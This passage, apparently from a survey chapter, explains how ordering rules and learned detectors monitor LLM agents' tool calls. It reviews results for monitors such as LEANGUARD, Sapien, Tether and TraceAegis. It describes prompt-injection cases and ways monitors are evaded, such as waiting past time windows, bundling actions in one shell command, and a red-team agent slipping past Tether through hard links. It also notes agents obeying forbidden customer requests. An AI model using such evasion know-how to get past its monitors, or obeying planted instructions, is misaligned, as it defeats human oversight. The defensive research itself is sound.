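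## Writing and enforcing ordering rules

An ordering rule names an action and the earlier events that would make it harmful. An online monitor checks the rule each time the agent proposes that action.

### Previous, once and since

Logicians have standard operators for conditions about the past. LEANGUARD, a monitor that checks each tool call before it runs, uses three of them, which Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, define roughly as follows:

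- Previous: a condition held at the last relevant event.
- Once: a matching event occurred at some earlier point.
- Since: a condition has held without a break since some earlier event.

"Previous" suits the check-and-use family. A rule might let the agent deploy a script only if the previous event for that script was a passed test. If the agent edits the script after testing it, the edit becomes the previous event and the monitor blocks the deployment. The builder should count only edits and tests as relevant, because otherwise opening the file after the test would also block the deployment.

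The credential example needs "once":

block an external call if once (credential read).

The logging example needs "since":

block a setting change if (no enable command) since (disable command).

In words, the monitor blocks the change if the agent has disabled logging and has not enabled it again.

Each of these operators needs only one bit of memory, which the monitor updates after every event:

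once p, after event t = p at t, or once p after event t − 1

p since q, after event t = q at t, or (p at t, and p since q after event t − 1).

For the logging rule, q is a disable command and p is any event other than an enable command. A disable command sets the bit to true, an enable command sets it to false, and all other events leave it unchanged.

The bit starts as false, so this version of the rule assumes that logging was on when the session began. A more cautious version permits a change only if a check has shown that logging is on and no disable command has been issued since. It blocks every change until the agent or the monitor has checked the server. LEANGUARD takes the cautious approach throughout, and denies a call if the evidence a rule needs is missing or malformed.

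LEANGUARD can also limit an operator to a period of time, or to events that concern one customer, conversation or resource. For example, a rule can require that the agent has looked up this particular order, so looking up a different one doesn't count.

### Turning a rule into a state machine

The logging rule uses the two-state machine described earlier and adds a verdict for each proposed change.

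| State | After an enable command | After a disable command | When the agent proposes a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | off | allow it and stay on |
| off | on | off | block it and stay off |

The next table runs the machine on two trajectories with the same four actions.

| Step | Harmful order | State after the step | Harmless order | State after the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | list administrators | on | list administrators | on |
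| 2 | disable logging | off | add administrator | on |
| 3 | add administrator: blocked | off | disable logging | off |
| 4 | move the log | off | move the log | off |

After the block at step 3, the agent can enable logging and propose the new administrator again, and the machine will allow it because the blocked change left the state as it was. *Tether* proves the same property for its own monitor, that a denied action never alters the monitor's record of the system.

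*Sapien* uses a larger machine because each of its policies describes every permitted sequence for one task. Suppose a user asks an agent to forward an invoice from Acme and to reply to a question from Bob. Both subtasks begin with a search of the inbox. When the agent searches for "Bob", the search could belong to either subtask, so Sapien keeps both possibilities. After the agent searches for "Acme", two possibilities remain, one in which the Acme search belongs to the invoice subtask and one in which the Bob search does. When the agent then forwards a message, Sapien discards the possibility in which the search assigned to the invoice subtask didn't return that message.

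### Rules about the future

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) shows that a monitor can enforce only safety properties if all it can do is watch a program run and stop it. A trajectory that breaks a safety property does so at a definite step, and nothing that happens later can repair it. "No external call after a credential read" is a safety property because the violation occurs at the call, and a monitor can stop the agent just before it.

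"The agent must eventually turn logging back on" is a liveness property, which requires something to happen without saying when. As with the lock that needs a later unlock, the monitor can never confirm that the agent has broken the rule.

A deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the agent must enable logging within 20 steps, the violation occurs at step 21 if logging is still off. The builder can enforce the deadline by blocking every call except the enable command once logging has been off for 20 steps. But an agent that stops calling tools never triggers this rule, so the monitor also needs a timer. Stopping the agent at the deadline doesn't turn logging on, so the software around the agent should do that or alert someone who can.

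Two agent monitors accept rules about later steps but enforce them only in part. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, which has an "After" rule that can require an agent to close any file it opens. When the agent proposes a call, Agent-C checks whether some continuation could still satisfy all the rules, so it allows the agent to open a file that can still be closed later. If the agent tries to finish with the file still open, Agent-C marks the session as ending in an error. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor of the same name that also waits until the end of the run to judge a requirement about a later step.

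Sapien leaves such requirements out. If the agent abandons its task because of planted instructions, it makes no forbidden call, so Sapien does not intervene.

### Which step to block

A monitor could prevent the credential leak by blocking either the read or the later external call. An invented set of 1,000 sessions illustrates the tradeoff. The agent reads a credential in 300 of them and then makes an external call in 120 of those 300. The credential leaks in three sessions, twice through an external call and once through the agent's reply to the user.

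| Step blocked | Sessions interrupted | Leaks prevented | Harmless sessions interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| credential read | 300 | 3 | 297 |
| external call after the read | 120 | 2 | 118 |

Blocking the agent from reading a credential prevents every leak but also stops all work that needs one. Blocking the external call interrupts fewer sessions, but the monitor must then cover every way that data can leave, including the agent's replies, which remain a gap. In LEANGUARD's tests on customer-service and travel tasks, attacks whose harm lay in the reply succeeded in 30.2% of sessions with the monitor, compared with 41.0% without it.

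A builder can set different rules for different files. The policy tested with Tether, for example, blocks the agent from reading files labelled "Secret" but lets it read files labelled "Sensitive", with restrictions on where their contents can go. The policy also refuses the agent higher privileges once the agent has read sensitive data or text from an untrusted source. This last rule covers the family of harms involving untrusted text and privileged actions.

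In the logging example, blocking the disable command is usually better. If the monitor waits until the change to act, logging stays off in the meantime, and the server doesn't record what anyone else does. The command is rare enough that asking a person each time adds little work.

The choice also affects whether the agent can recover from a block. An agent can satisfy the logging rule by turning logging back on, but it can't undo a credential read, so a block triggered by one requires someone to make an exception.

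Telling the agent which rule it broke helps somewhat. When LEANGUARD reported only that a call had not run, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 34 of 620 denied actions (5.5%). When it named the rule and gave a hint, they completed 48 of 526 (9.1%). The policy forbids many of the other actions outright, so a low completion rate is not in itself a fault.

Sankar and colleagues also tested a program that searches for a permitted version of a denied call. It found one for 88 of the 252 denials caused by the call's arguments, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Editing the call can't repair an ordering violation, because the agent has to carry out another step first.

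### Ordering rules for security logs

Many organisations already use software that searches their security logs for combinations of events, and a builder can reuse it as a post hoc monitor. The rule languages distinguish between "all of these events, in any order" and "these events, in this order", and rule writers can easily choose the wrong one.

Sigma is an open format for detection rules that security products can run. Its "temporal" correlation matches when all the listed events occur within a given period, in any order. Its "temporal_ordered" correlation also requires them to occur in the listed order. In the logging example, a "temporal" rule would raise an alert for both trajectories in the table above, while a "temporal_ordered" rule would raise one only for the harmful trajectory.

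The Event Query Language (EQL), from the search company Elastic, has a "sequence" query for events in a given order and a "sample" query for events in any order. A sequence can end with an "until" condition, which cancels a partial match. A builder could search for a disable command followed by a new administrator, with an enable command as the "until" condition. This gives the same result as the "since" rule if all the events fall within the query's time limit.

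A patient attacker can get around the time limit. If a rule allows 30 minutes between the two events, an agent that waits 31 minutes avoids it. A two-state machine has no time limit, so waiting doesn't evade it. The builder should also group events by server or session, because otherwise one agent's disable command and another agent's unrelated change could match the rule.

### Five agent monitors compared

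The five monitors differ in what their rules can express.

| Monitor | What a rule can express | When the monitor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-C | one call must come before or after another, with conditions on arguments, earlier outputs and the system's current state | while the model writes the call, or just after |
| VIGIL | a step must come earlier or later, and must concern the same file or other item | before the call runs, or at the end for later steps |
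| Sapien | the permitted sequences for one task, with arguments taken from earlier results | before the call runs |
| LEANGUARD | "previous", "once" and "since", for one customer, conversation or resource, with time limits | before the call runs |
| Tether | what an action may do with data, given labels that follow the data from file to file | after a trial run, before the effects become permanent |

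In Agent-C, the credential rule forbids a credential read followed by an external call. The language has no direct equivalent of "since", but a rule can query a system's current state, so a builder could have the monitor check with the server that logging is on before each change.

If the developer runs the model on their own machines, Agent-C can delete just the part of a call that breaks a rule and have the model rewrite it. If the model runs behind a company's web service, Agent-C has to request a whole new call. For the small model Qwen3-8B, rewriting only that part used up to 54% less output text than requesting a new call.

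### Results on customer-service tasks

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks with written company policies. The benchmark has 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline, and a language model plays the customer. The table gives the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025.

| Tasks | Runs that followed every rule, without Agent-C | With Agent-C | Completed within the rules, without Agent-C | With Agent-C |
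|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 93.0% | 100% | 76.5% | 80.5% |
| Airline | 70.0% | 100% | 42.0% | 43.5% |

The 100% figures follow from the design, since Agent-C doesn't let a call run if it breaks a rule. They don't show that the rules were complete. The completion rate is more informative, but it counts only runs that followed the rules, so it can rise simply because fewer runs break them.

Kamath and colleagues also wrote 17 shop tasks in which the customer tries to get something forbidden, such as a refund to a different account. Claude Sonnet 4.5 carried out the harmful request in five of the 17 tasks (29.4%) without Agent-C and in none with it.

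LEANGUARD's main test used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds a telephone company domain. Sankar and colleagues wrote 45 rules for the benchmark's three domains and ran five Qwen models, from very small to medium-sized. Without the monitor, the agents made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something, in 28 of 1,390 sessions (about 2%), and with it they made none. Task success was 72.7% without the monitor and 70.9% when the monitor explained its denials, a difference small enough to be due to chance. When the monitor gave no explanation, success was 68.9%, a drop from the unmonitored rate that is unlikely to be due to chance.

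Few of these violations depended on order alone. LEANGUARD stopped 1,702 calls on τ²-bench, and Sankar and colleagues attribute 411 of them, about a quarter, to a missing earlier step or a wrong order. Some of the 411 also broke other kinds of rule. In most of the 411, the agent acted before identifying the customer or looking up the record, which set memory is enough to catch.

### Results on attacks

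Sankar and colleagues also tested LEANGUARD on DTap, a collection of attacks on agents. With LEANGUARD, the success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% for attacks that gave the agent malicious instructions directly, and from 22.3% to 3.8% for attacks that hid the instructions in material the agent read.

But the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because LEANGUARD could approve only actions that read data. The telephone-company tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require the agent to change anything. On those tasks, the completion rate for ordinary tasks stayed at about 75%, while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

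Sapien's designers assumed that an attacker already controlled the agent and asked whether any permitted sequence of calls would achieve the attacker's goal. They compared Sapien with a simple list of permitted tools for each task.

| Test | Attack cases | Blocked by the tool list | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 97 short tasks | 949 | 83–87% | 93–95% |
| Toolathlon, 108 longer tasks | 212 | 32% | 65% |

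The ranges cover four models, and the Toolathlon row is for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Unlike the tool list, Sapien also restricts arguments, so the gap between the two columns doesn't isolate the effect of ordering rules. On AgentDojo, agents completed one to five fewer of the 97 tasks with Sapien than with no policy. On Toolathlon, the success rate was within 4% of the rate with no policy.

VIGIL and Tether used recorded runs. On 152 labelled runs, VIGIL detected 95.8% of violations with a precision of 89.6%. Li and colleagues put VIGIL's false-positive rate below 10%. If that rate were 10% and only 2% of runs broke a rule, its precision would be about 16%.

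Tether's designers replayed sessions from two collections in which agents administer servers or write software. In some sessions, the agent had a hidden harmful task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks and interrupted 74 of 1,590 harmless sessions (4.7%). Anthropic's automated monitor, with its default rules, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless sessions.

These figures probably overstate how well Tether works. The test included only sessions whose actions Tether can interpret, so it left out background programs and databases. The designers also refined the policy by running earlier versions on benchmark trajectories, so its rules may fit those trajectories better than new ones.

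### The delay that checking adds

Checking a rule takes little time compared with running the agent, but other parts of a monitor can be slow. Sapien's ordinary checks took less than a millisecond each. However, a language model has to write a new policy for every task, which took 148 seconds on average on Toolathlon. The average task therefore took 679 seconds with Sapien and 548 without it, even though the agent often needed fewer steps with Sapien.

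Qwen3-32B took an average of 480 seconds per τ-bench task with Agent-C and 333 seconds without it. Tether's delay comes from recording each command's requests to the operating system. Its designers say their recording tool slowed the experiments significantly, and they suggest faster tools.

### Orderings that nobody foresaw

A rule against a harmful ordering works only if someone thought of that ordering. One solution is to list what the agent may do and block everything else. LEANGUARD denies any action that no rule permits, and Sapien denies any call that doesn't fit the permitted sequences for the task. A new kind of attack then fails unless it uses only permitted steps in a permitted order.

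However, the monitor also blocks legitimate approaches that nobody foresaw. In one of Sapien's tests, the policy specified a booking for "London Luxury Hotel", but the database listed the hotel as "London Luxury". On AgentDojo, the agent found a permitted alternative after only 17 of 54 blocked calls.

Language models can reduce the work of writing rules. Kamath and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 turn the shop's written policy into Agent-C rules. On the 115 shop tasks, Qwen3-8B had exactly the same compliance and completion rates with these rules as with handwritten ones. VIGIL similarly derives rules from the documentation for agents' skills, which are packages of instructions and tools. In 216 runs with published skills, it found 34 confirmed violations of the documentation or other stated rules.

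These methods still require someone to describe the ordering in words. A detector can instead learn the usual order from past sessions, as TraceAegis does, but an unusual order isn't necessarily harmful.

### Shell commands that hide several actions

Rules about tool calls work poorly when one tool can do almost anything. An agent with a shell can read a credential and send it elsewhere in a single command, for example by running a script. The trajectory then contains only one step, called "run command", so a rule about the order of two steps cannot be applied.

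The simplest response is to forbid such tools. LEANGUARD stops any call whose effect it cannot determine, and these made up 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks on DTap. Sapien's Toolathlon setup disabled the tool for running Python and allowed only specified shell commands. Neither approach suits a coding agent, which needs a shell for most of its work.

Tether instead runs each command in a temporary copy of the file system and records its requests to the operating system. It uses these requests to infer a series of simpler actions, such as "read", "copy" and "upload". It holds outgoing network requests until it has checked them against the policy. Tether applies the changes to the real system if the policy allows everything, and discards them otherwise. The ordering rule therefore applies to the actions inside the command as well as to the command as a whole.

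This approach depends on recognising every way to move data. When Tether's designers had another AI agent try to bypass an early version, 40% of the agent's attacks succeeded. One cause was that Tether did not follow hard links, which give the same file a second name. After the designers fixed the faults they found, none of the attacks succeeded.

Some attacks, such as a harmful edit to a program the agent is allowed to edit, also leave no trace in the flow of data. The designers estimate that 28.2% of the sessions in one collection and 22.1% in the other require something that can judge content.

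### Sends that contain nothing secret

The simple "once" rule blocks every external call an agent makes after reading a credential, even though many of these calls contain nothing secret. Each false alarm interrupts ordinary work, such as downloading a library or notifying a colleague.

A more precise rule checks what the agent sends. Tether gives each file a label, such as "Public" or "Sensitive", and copies the label whenever the agent copies the data. In its main example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the file's label has changed. The label stays with the inventory even if the agent first copies it through several temporary files.

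Labels help less once the model has read the secret, because the model could write it into any later message. Tether therefore keeps a label for the model's context too. Suppose the builder labels .env as "Sensitive" in the deploy example. Under Tether's sample policy, the agent can upload the session log before it reads .env but not afterwards, unless the support site is on a list of approved hosts. Both decisions are correct, but the policy would also block the upload of an unrelated screenshot after the read, as the simple rule would.

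The builder can avoid this by keeping the token out of the agent's context, for example by having the deployment script read .env itself. The script should also print nothing, because Tether treats any output from a program that has opened .env as if it might contain the token.

The same caution causes false alarms when a program opens a secret file without using its contents. An agent that searches every file on a server for a word also opens the secret ones, and Tether then restricts what it can do. Such searches caused 17 of Tether's 74 false alarms. Another 50 came from agents making edits to protected files that the task did not call for, and the designers consider it reasonable to block those edits.

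Binding a rule to particular values can also catch harm that a looser rule would miss. In VIGIL's main example, software for a self-driving car estimates the camera's motion and uses the estimate to mark moving objects in a video. VIGIL's rule requires the agent to check that particular estimate before anything uses it. In one recorded run, the agent checked only the final result, so the rule flags the run. A rule that required only some check by the end would have passed it.

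Even with labels and values, a monitor with Tether's measured recall and false-positive rate would have a precision of only about 30% if 2% of sessions were attacks.

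## Training a detector on the order of actions

A builder can train a detector on recorded sessions instead of writing a rule for every harmful ordering. An anomaly detector learns from normal sessions and flags those that differ too much from them. A classifier learns from sessions labelled as attacks or as harmless. *A Survey of Intrusion Detection Systems Leveraging Host Data* (Glass-Vanderlan, Iannacone and colleagues, 2018) reports that anomaly detectors can catch attacks nobody has seen before but raise more false alarms. They may also treat an attack as normal if the training sessions contained one.

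Either kind of detector can use the order of actions or ignore it. Security researchers tried both options on ordinary programs long before language-model agents existed.

### History: short sequences of system calls

A system call is a request from a program to the operating system, for example to open a file or start another program. A program does damage through its system calls, much as an agent does damage through its tool calls.

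Forrest, Hofmeyr and colleagues (1996), in *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes*, built an anomaly detector from short sequences of system calls. They studied programs that run with full administrative rights, mainly sendmail, which delivers email. For every call in a normal run, they recorded in a database which call followed it at each distance up to k. They ignored the arguments and the time between calls. In a new run, they counted a mismatch whenever one call followed another at a distance not recorded for that pair.

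The 112 messages used to build the database were designed to cover sendmail's normal behaviour and produced over 1.5 million system calls. With windows of six calls, the database had only about 1,500 entries, and almost no new ones appeared after the first 3,000 calls. Sendmail's calls follow one another in so few ways that an unusual sequence is easy to notice.

The table gives the mismatches in typical runs with windows of six calls.

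| Event | Mismatches | Share of all comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Attack that adds text to a protected file | 95 | 4.1% |
| Attack through the system log, four runs | 137 to 470 | 1.5% to 4.2% |
| Attack through an old mail alias | 24 | 0.3% |
| Attack on the printing program | 12 | 1.4% |
| Two failed attacks | 36 and 157 | 0.4% and 1.7% |
| Mail forwarding loop, an innocent error | 58 | 1.8% |

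The forwarding loop had a higher share of mismatches than two of the successful attacks, because mismatches measure how unfamiliar a run is rather than how harmful. Forrest and colleagues set no threshold for an alarm, so their results don't include a false-alarm rate. In *Intrusion Detection using Sequences of System Calls* (1998), Hofmeyr, Forrest and Somayaji collected normal behaviour from real users as well as from artificial tests, and again found that short sequences separated normal runs from abnormal ones well.

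Forrest and colleagues expected their method to miss race conditions, one kind of order-dependent harm. In a typical case, an administrative program creates a file and then restricts access to it, and an attacker takes the file between those two steps. The program makes its usual calls in their usual order, so its record looks normal. The harm depends on the order of the attacker's calls relative to the program's, and a database built from one program at a time doesn't contain that order.

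### A window database for the deploy example

The same method works on an agent's trajectory. Suppose k is 3 and the database contains one normal session, the deploy example in its harmless order. The builder labels the read of .env as a credential read to distinguish it from the read of deploy.sh.

| Step | Next step | Second step after | Third step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | read script | run | upload |
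| read script | run | upload | credential read |
| run | upload | credential read | message |
| upload | credential read | message | none |
| credential read | message | none | none |

For a session of L steps, the number of comparisons is

k(L − (k + 1)/2),

which is 3 × (6 − 2) = 12 here, the number of entries in the table.

Now the agent reads the credential before the upload. The next table shows the same comparisons for this session, with the mismatches in capitals.

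| Step | Next step | Second step after | Third step after |
|---|---|---|---|
| list | read script | run | CREDENTIAL READ |
| read script | run | CREDENTIAL READ | UPLOAD |
| run | CREDENTIAL READ | UPLOAD | message |
| credential read | UPLOAD | MESSAGE | none |
| upload | MESSAGE | none | none |

Eight of the 12 comparisons are mismatches. A bag-of-actions monitor would find no difference between the two sessions.

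However, the method also produces mismatches for orderings that don't matter. If the agent reads deploy.sh before listing the folder and otherwise keeps the harmless order, six of the 12 comparisons are mismatches. The builder can add this session to the database, which reduces its mismatches to zero and leaves the harmful session with six.

Adding more normal sessions to the database would weaken the detector further. An agent often reads a credential and then uploads something unrelated, such as a screenshot. Once the database contains enough of these sessions, reading a credential and then uploading it looks normal too, because the database doesn't record what the agent uploaded.

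### History: counting the calls instead

Kang, Fuller and Honavar (2005), in *Learning classifiers for misuse and anomaly detection*, ignored the order of a program's system calls and counted them instead. They represented each run as a "bag of system calls", a list (c₁, …, cₙ) in which cᵢ is the number of times the program made call i. They trained standard machine-learning methods on these counts, using recordings from the University of New Mexico, where Forrest's group worked, and from MIT Lincoln Laboratory. Detectors trained on these counts were effective, and often did better than methods that look for unfamiliar short sequences.

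The attacks may explain much of this result. Forrest and colleagues noted that a successful intruder will very probably need to start a new process, and that inserted code will probably produce sequences of calls not in the database. Starting a process adds calls, and inserted code may add more, so an attack can change the counts as well as the order. The learning methods may also have helped, because a classifier trained on labelled attacks has information that a database of normal behaviour lacks.

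Later detectors counted calls within short windows. Abed, Clancy and Levy (2016), in *Applying Bag of System Calls for Anomalous Behavior Detection*, monitored a container running the database server MySQL. They counted how often each system call appeared in every window of ten calls, and stored each set of counts that occurred during normal work. To simulate an attack, they ran an automated tool that tries to break into databases. The detector flagged all of the attack data, with a false-positive rate of 0.58%.

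Counting within windows keeps a little of the order. Swapping two neighbouring calls in the middle of a long run changes only the two windows that contain one of the calls but not the other. Abed and colleagues raised an alarm only when a batch of 5,000 calls had more than 500 unfamiliar windows, so a single swap could not trigger one by itself. The attack they tested was much easier to detect because it produced an average of 2,862 unfamiliar windows per batch, compared with 16 during normal work.

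Detectors being compared often differ in more than how they treat order. Abed and colleagues describe two detectors that other researchers built for virtual machines. One counted calls within windows and made no errors. The other used a hidden Markov model, which estimates how likely each sequence of calls is, and detected 97% of attacks. But the counting detector was trained on about 59 million calls and the hidden Markov model on 780,000, so we can't tell from these results whether order helped.

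### Learned step order in TraceAegis

TraceAegis (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) is an anomaly detector that learns the usual order of an agent's tool calls. It uses only the calls, their outputs and their order, which a gateway between the agent and its tools can record.

Their main example is an agent that directs patients to hospital departments. It looks up the patient's symptoms, analyses the description and then contacts one or more departments. TraceAegis arranges the tools in levels, with the lookup on the first, the analysis on the second and all the departments on the third. It then splits each session into short paths through the levels:

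- lookup → analysis → orthopaedics
- lookup → analysis → psychiatry

A session that contacts psychiatry before orthopaedics gives the same two paths. TraceAegis therefore ignores the order of the departments but requires the lookup to come before the analysis. Converting a trajectory to a standard form has a similar effect, but TraceAegis uses past sessions rather than a swap test to infer which steps are interchangeable.

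This inference could go wrong for the deploy agent if normal sessions contain credential reads both before and after uploads. TraceAegis could then put the two tools on the same level and treat their order as irrelevant. Its design also assumes that new sessions can add relations between tools but never remove one, so more data would not correct the mistake.

Next, a language model summarises the conditions for each path, for example that knee pain or arm pain leads to orthopaedics. When a new session arrives, TraceAegis first checks whether the session's paths are familiar. If they are, it then checks whether the session's contents fit the conditions. This second check can flag a session in which the agent sends a patient with foot pain to the ear, nose and throat department.

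Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on the hospital agent with 150 unfamiliar sequences and 150 familiar sequences that had the wrong contents. Using the language model DeepSeek-V3, TraceAegis detected 141 of the unfamiliar sequences and 148 of the familiar ones. DeepSeek-V3 on its own detected 120 and 113. The published scores imply that TraceAegis raised about ten false alarms in 300 normal sessions. If 2% of sessions were attacks, about 37% of its alarms would be correct.

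The 150 unfamiliar sequences are only partly a test of order. They averaged 3.4 calls, compared with 4.7 in normal sessions, so many of them must differ from normal sessions in the tools the agent called or how often it called them. A bag-of-actions monitor might have detected some of them.

A second test took place inside a technology company, where a team attacked an agent that looks for security flaws in software. Of 140 attacks designed to disturb the agent's sequence of calls, TraceAegis detected 132 (94.3%). The agent normally works in five stages:

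1. collect context
2. preprocess it
3. retrieve and analyse code
4. run the code to verify the findings
5. write the report

In one attack, the team hid instructions in a configuration file in a public code repository. After retrieving the file, the agent wrote its report before verifying the findings, so the report was incomplete or corrupted. TraceAegis detected that stages 4 and 5 had swapped places, which is direct evidence that it can respond to the order of steps. The attack also replaced a normal web address with a script that opened an outside connection, and TraceAegis flagged that change separately.

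The 94.3% figure is recall, so it doesn't measure how often TraceAegis would interrupt the company's normal work. An agent with five fixed stages is also a favourable case. A coding agent may read, edit and test files in a different order in every session, which would leave few stable paths to learn.

Liu and colleagues also tested TraceAegis with parts removed. Without the levels and short paths, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) on the hospital agent fell from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. But removing the levels also merged the conditions for different departments into confused rules. The drop therefore measures the value of splitting sessions into paths, and order is only one part of that.

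### Neural networks that read a sequence

The gated recurrent unit (GRU) that Abbasi and colleagues trained updates its running summary after each step by the formula

hₜ = (1 − zₜ)hₜ₋₁ + zₜcₜ.

Here hₜ is the list of numbers that forms the summary after step t, and cₜ is a candidate for the new summary, computed from the current step and the old summary. The gate zₜ is a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that controls how much of each old value the candidate replaces.

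In the logging example, training could set one gate close to 1 for the enable and disable commands and close to 0 for everything else. The corresponding number in the summary would then record which of the two commands came last, as the two-state machine does. But the network will learn this only if doing so reduces its errors on the training sessions.

Abbasi and colleagues used a small network with about 22,000 parameters. It represents each tool name as 32 numbers and summarises the sequence of calls in another 64. After the last call, it combines this summary with the ten behavioural features, such as trajectory length, to produce a score. It reads at most the last 16 calls of a session, so it cannot link a credential read to an upload 40 calls later.

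A sequence autoencoder compresses a sequence into a short summary and then reconstructs the original from it. If it was trained on normal sessions, it usually reconstructs unfamiliar ones less accurately, so the reconstruction error can serve as an anomaly score. Familiar actions in an unfamiliar order can also produce a large error, because the autoencoder has to reproduce each action in its original position.

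*Trajectory Guard* belongs to this family. Abbasi and colleagues describe it as a siamese recurrent autoencoder, meaning that it uses networks with the same weights so their outputs can be compared. Zavrak instead lists it as a set of lightweight rules, but Abbasi and colleagues checked their description against the paper's full text. The additional test sets in *Trajectory Guard*, taken from other sources, contained only anomalies, so they could be used to measure recall but not false alarms.

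A transformer compares each step with the other steps directly, instead of passing a summary along the sequence. It usually needs a code for each step's position. Without these codes, a transformer that compares every step with every other and averages the results is permutation-invariant, meaning that it gives the same output whatever order the steps are in.

DriftNet, a detector from 2026, applies a transformer to step embeddings. Its code is not public, so Abbasi and colleagues built their own version. They wrote each step as text containing the tool name, the arguments and the output, then used a ready-made language encoder to turn that text into an embedding. The encoder can represent any tool name, so the transformer can handle a new tool more easily than the GRU can. The transformer also receives information from the full text of each step, so it has many ways to recognise an attack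 without using order.

### Results on AgentDrift

Abbasi and colleagues compared these approaches on AgentDrift, a collection of 12,536 trajectories that a language model generated for email, banking, web, coding and medical tasks. In the attacked trajectories, text in a tool's output redirects the agent towards an attacker's goal, either immediately or after a delay.

| Detector | Input | Information about step order | AUROC |
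|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | tool counts | none | 0.777 |
| Logistic regression | behavioural features | almost none | 0.830 |
| Logistic regression | tool counts and behavioural features | almost none | 0.879 |
| GRU | tool sequence and behavioural features | last 16 calls | 0.936 |
| Transformer | embeddings of each step's text | sequence of steps | 0.998 |
| Logistic regression | weighted words and word pairs | almost none | 0.999 |

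The ten behavioural features capture almost nothing about order. The one exception counts immediate repeats, meaning calls to the same tool twice in a row. The sequence read, read, upload contains one repeat, while read, upload, read contains none. This count doesn't show whether a read came before an upload.

The GRU scored 0.057 higher than logistic regression on counts and behaviour, with a 95% interval of 0.043 to 0.071. With thresholds fixed on the training data and a 2% attack rate, the GRU would raise 58 alerts per 1,000 sessions, compared with 203 for the logistic regression, and its precision would be 0.238 instead of 0.076. But it would find fewer of the attacks, with a recall of 0.682 instead of 0.771.

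This comparison is the study's best evidence that order helps, but the two models differ in more than their use of order. Logistic regression multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results. Unless the builder adds a feature for the combination, it cannot represent the rule that a credential read and an upload are suspicious only when both occur. A GRU can learn such combinations, which don't depend on order. Some or all of the 0.057 difference could therefore come from the GRU's greater flexibility.

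Abbasi and colleagues also hid the tool names during testing by replacing them with a single "unknown" label.

| Share of calls with known tools | Logistic regression on counts and behaviour | GRU |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.879 | 0.936 |
| 0% | 0.787 | 0.674 |

When every tool name was hidden, the GRU did worse than logistic regression on behaviour alone, which stayed at 0.830. This was mostly because the training sessions contained no unknown tools, so the GRU had never learned how to handle the "unknown" label. When Abbasi and colleagues replaced a fifth of the tool names with that label during training, the GRU scored 0.794 with every name hidden and 0.943 with every name visible.

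The fall to 0.674 shows that the GRU depends on knowing which tools were used. It doesn't measure how much the GRU used their order, because hiding the names makes all the labels identical, which removes both the identity of the actions and their order.

New tools are common in practice, so this weakness matters for a deployed monitor. Abbasi and colleagues trained detectors on four domains and tested them on a fifth, whose tools were all new, repeating the test for each of the five domains. The GRU's AUROC fell to between 0.639 and 0.736, and the GRU ranked below logistic regression on counts and behaviour in every test.

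### Surface text that separates the classes

A detector that mostly ignores order got the highest score in the study. It uses TF-IDF, which weights each word or word pair by how often it occurs in a session and how rare it is in other sessions. A logistic regression combines these weights.

The word pairs preserve some word order, but very little of the order of the agent's steps. In the deploy example, swapping the credential read and the upload leaves the single words and the pairs within each step unchanged. Only the pairs that join the end of one step to the beginning of the next can change, and there are three of these around the two steps.

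With an AUROC of 0.999, the detector has almost no room to improve by using the order of actions. On AgentDrift, a model with access to the full text can classify nearly every session without using the order of the steps, so training does little to make it learn that order.

Each kind of session came from a different template, so the token "2026" was only one of many clues in the text. When Abbasi and colleagues removed digits, anonymized names or hid details of the simulated users, the AUROC changed by at most 0.001.

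The behavioural features contain a similar clue. The average length of a tool's output had the largest weight in the logistic regression on behaviour alone. Even the harmless steps in attacked sessions had short outputs, which suggests the length reflects how the language model generated the sessions. Removing the two output-length features lowered this detector's AUROC by 0.112 to 0.221 on domains absent from training. The GRU also receives both features, so its score reflects this clue as well as the sequence of tools.

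AgentDojo, a benchmark with recorded runs of real agents, has a different flaw. Five fixed phrases from the attackers' instructions appear in 99.6% of the sessions where the attack succeeded and in none of the harmless ones. A rule that searches for those phrases separates these two groups with an AUROC of 0.998. It would also flag 94.7% of the sessions where an attack failed, because it detects the instructions rather than whether the agent followed them.

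Abbasi and colleagues tested whether training on AgentDrift helped on AgentDojo.

| Detector | Trained and tested on AgentDrift | Trained and tested on AgentDojo | Trained on AgentDrift, tested on AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression on counts and behaviour | 0.879 | 0.797 | 0.473 |
| GRU | 0.936 | 0.840 | 0.513 |
| Transformer on step embeddings | 0.998 | 0.956 | 0.481 |
| Weighted words and word pairs | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.520 |

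None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift did better than chance on AgentDojo. Only seven of AgentDojo's 67 tools occur in AgentDrift, which explains part of the failure for the GRU and the tool counts, but the detectors that read text also failed. The benchmarks also differ in their attacks, the source of their sessions and the meaning of their labels, so the results don't show which difference caused the failure. A language-model monitor trained on neither benchmark did transfer.

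Within AgentDojo, the GRU again scored higher than logistic regression on counts and behaviour, but only by 0.043, and the intervals around the two scores overlap widely. These results come from user tasks that were absent from training. When Abbasi and colleagues instead held out the attackers' goals, the detectors without access to the text scored between 0.645 and 0.719, which suggests that these detectors had partly learned which tools particular attacks use.

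### Graph networks and pooled text

Zavrak asked which features and models best detect attacks in agents' tool calls. The main test used RAS-Eval, a collection with 605 harmless sessions and 3,797 attacked ones. Zavrak trained and tested the models on different tasks, and compared those that use the links between calls with those that ignore them.

| Model | Input | AUROC |
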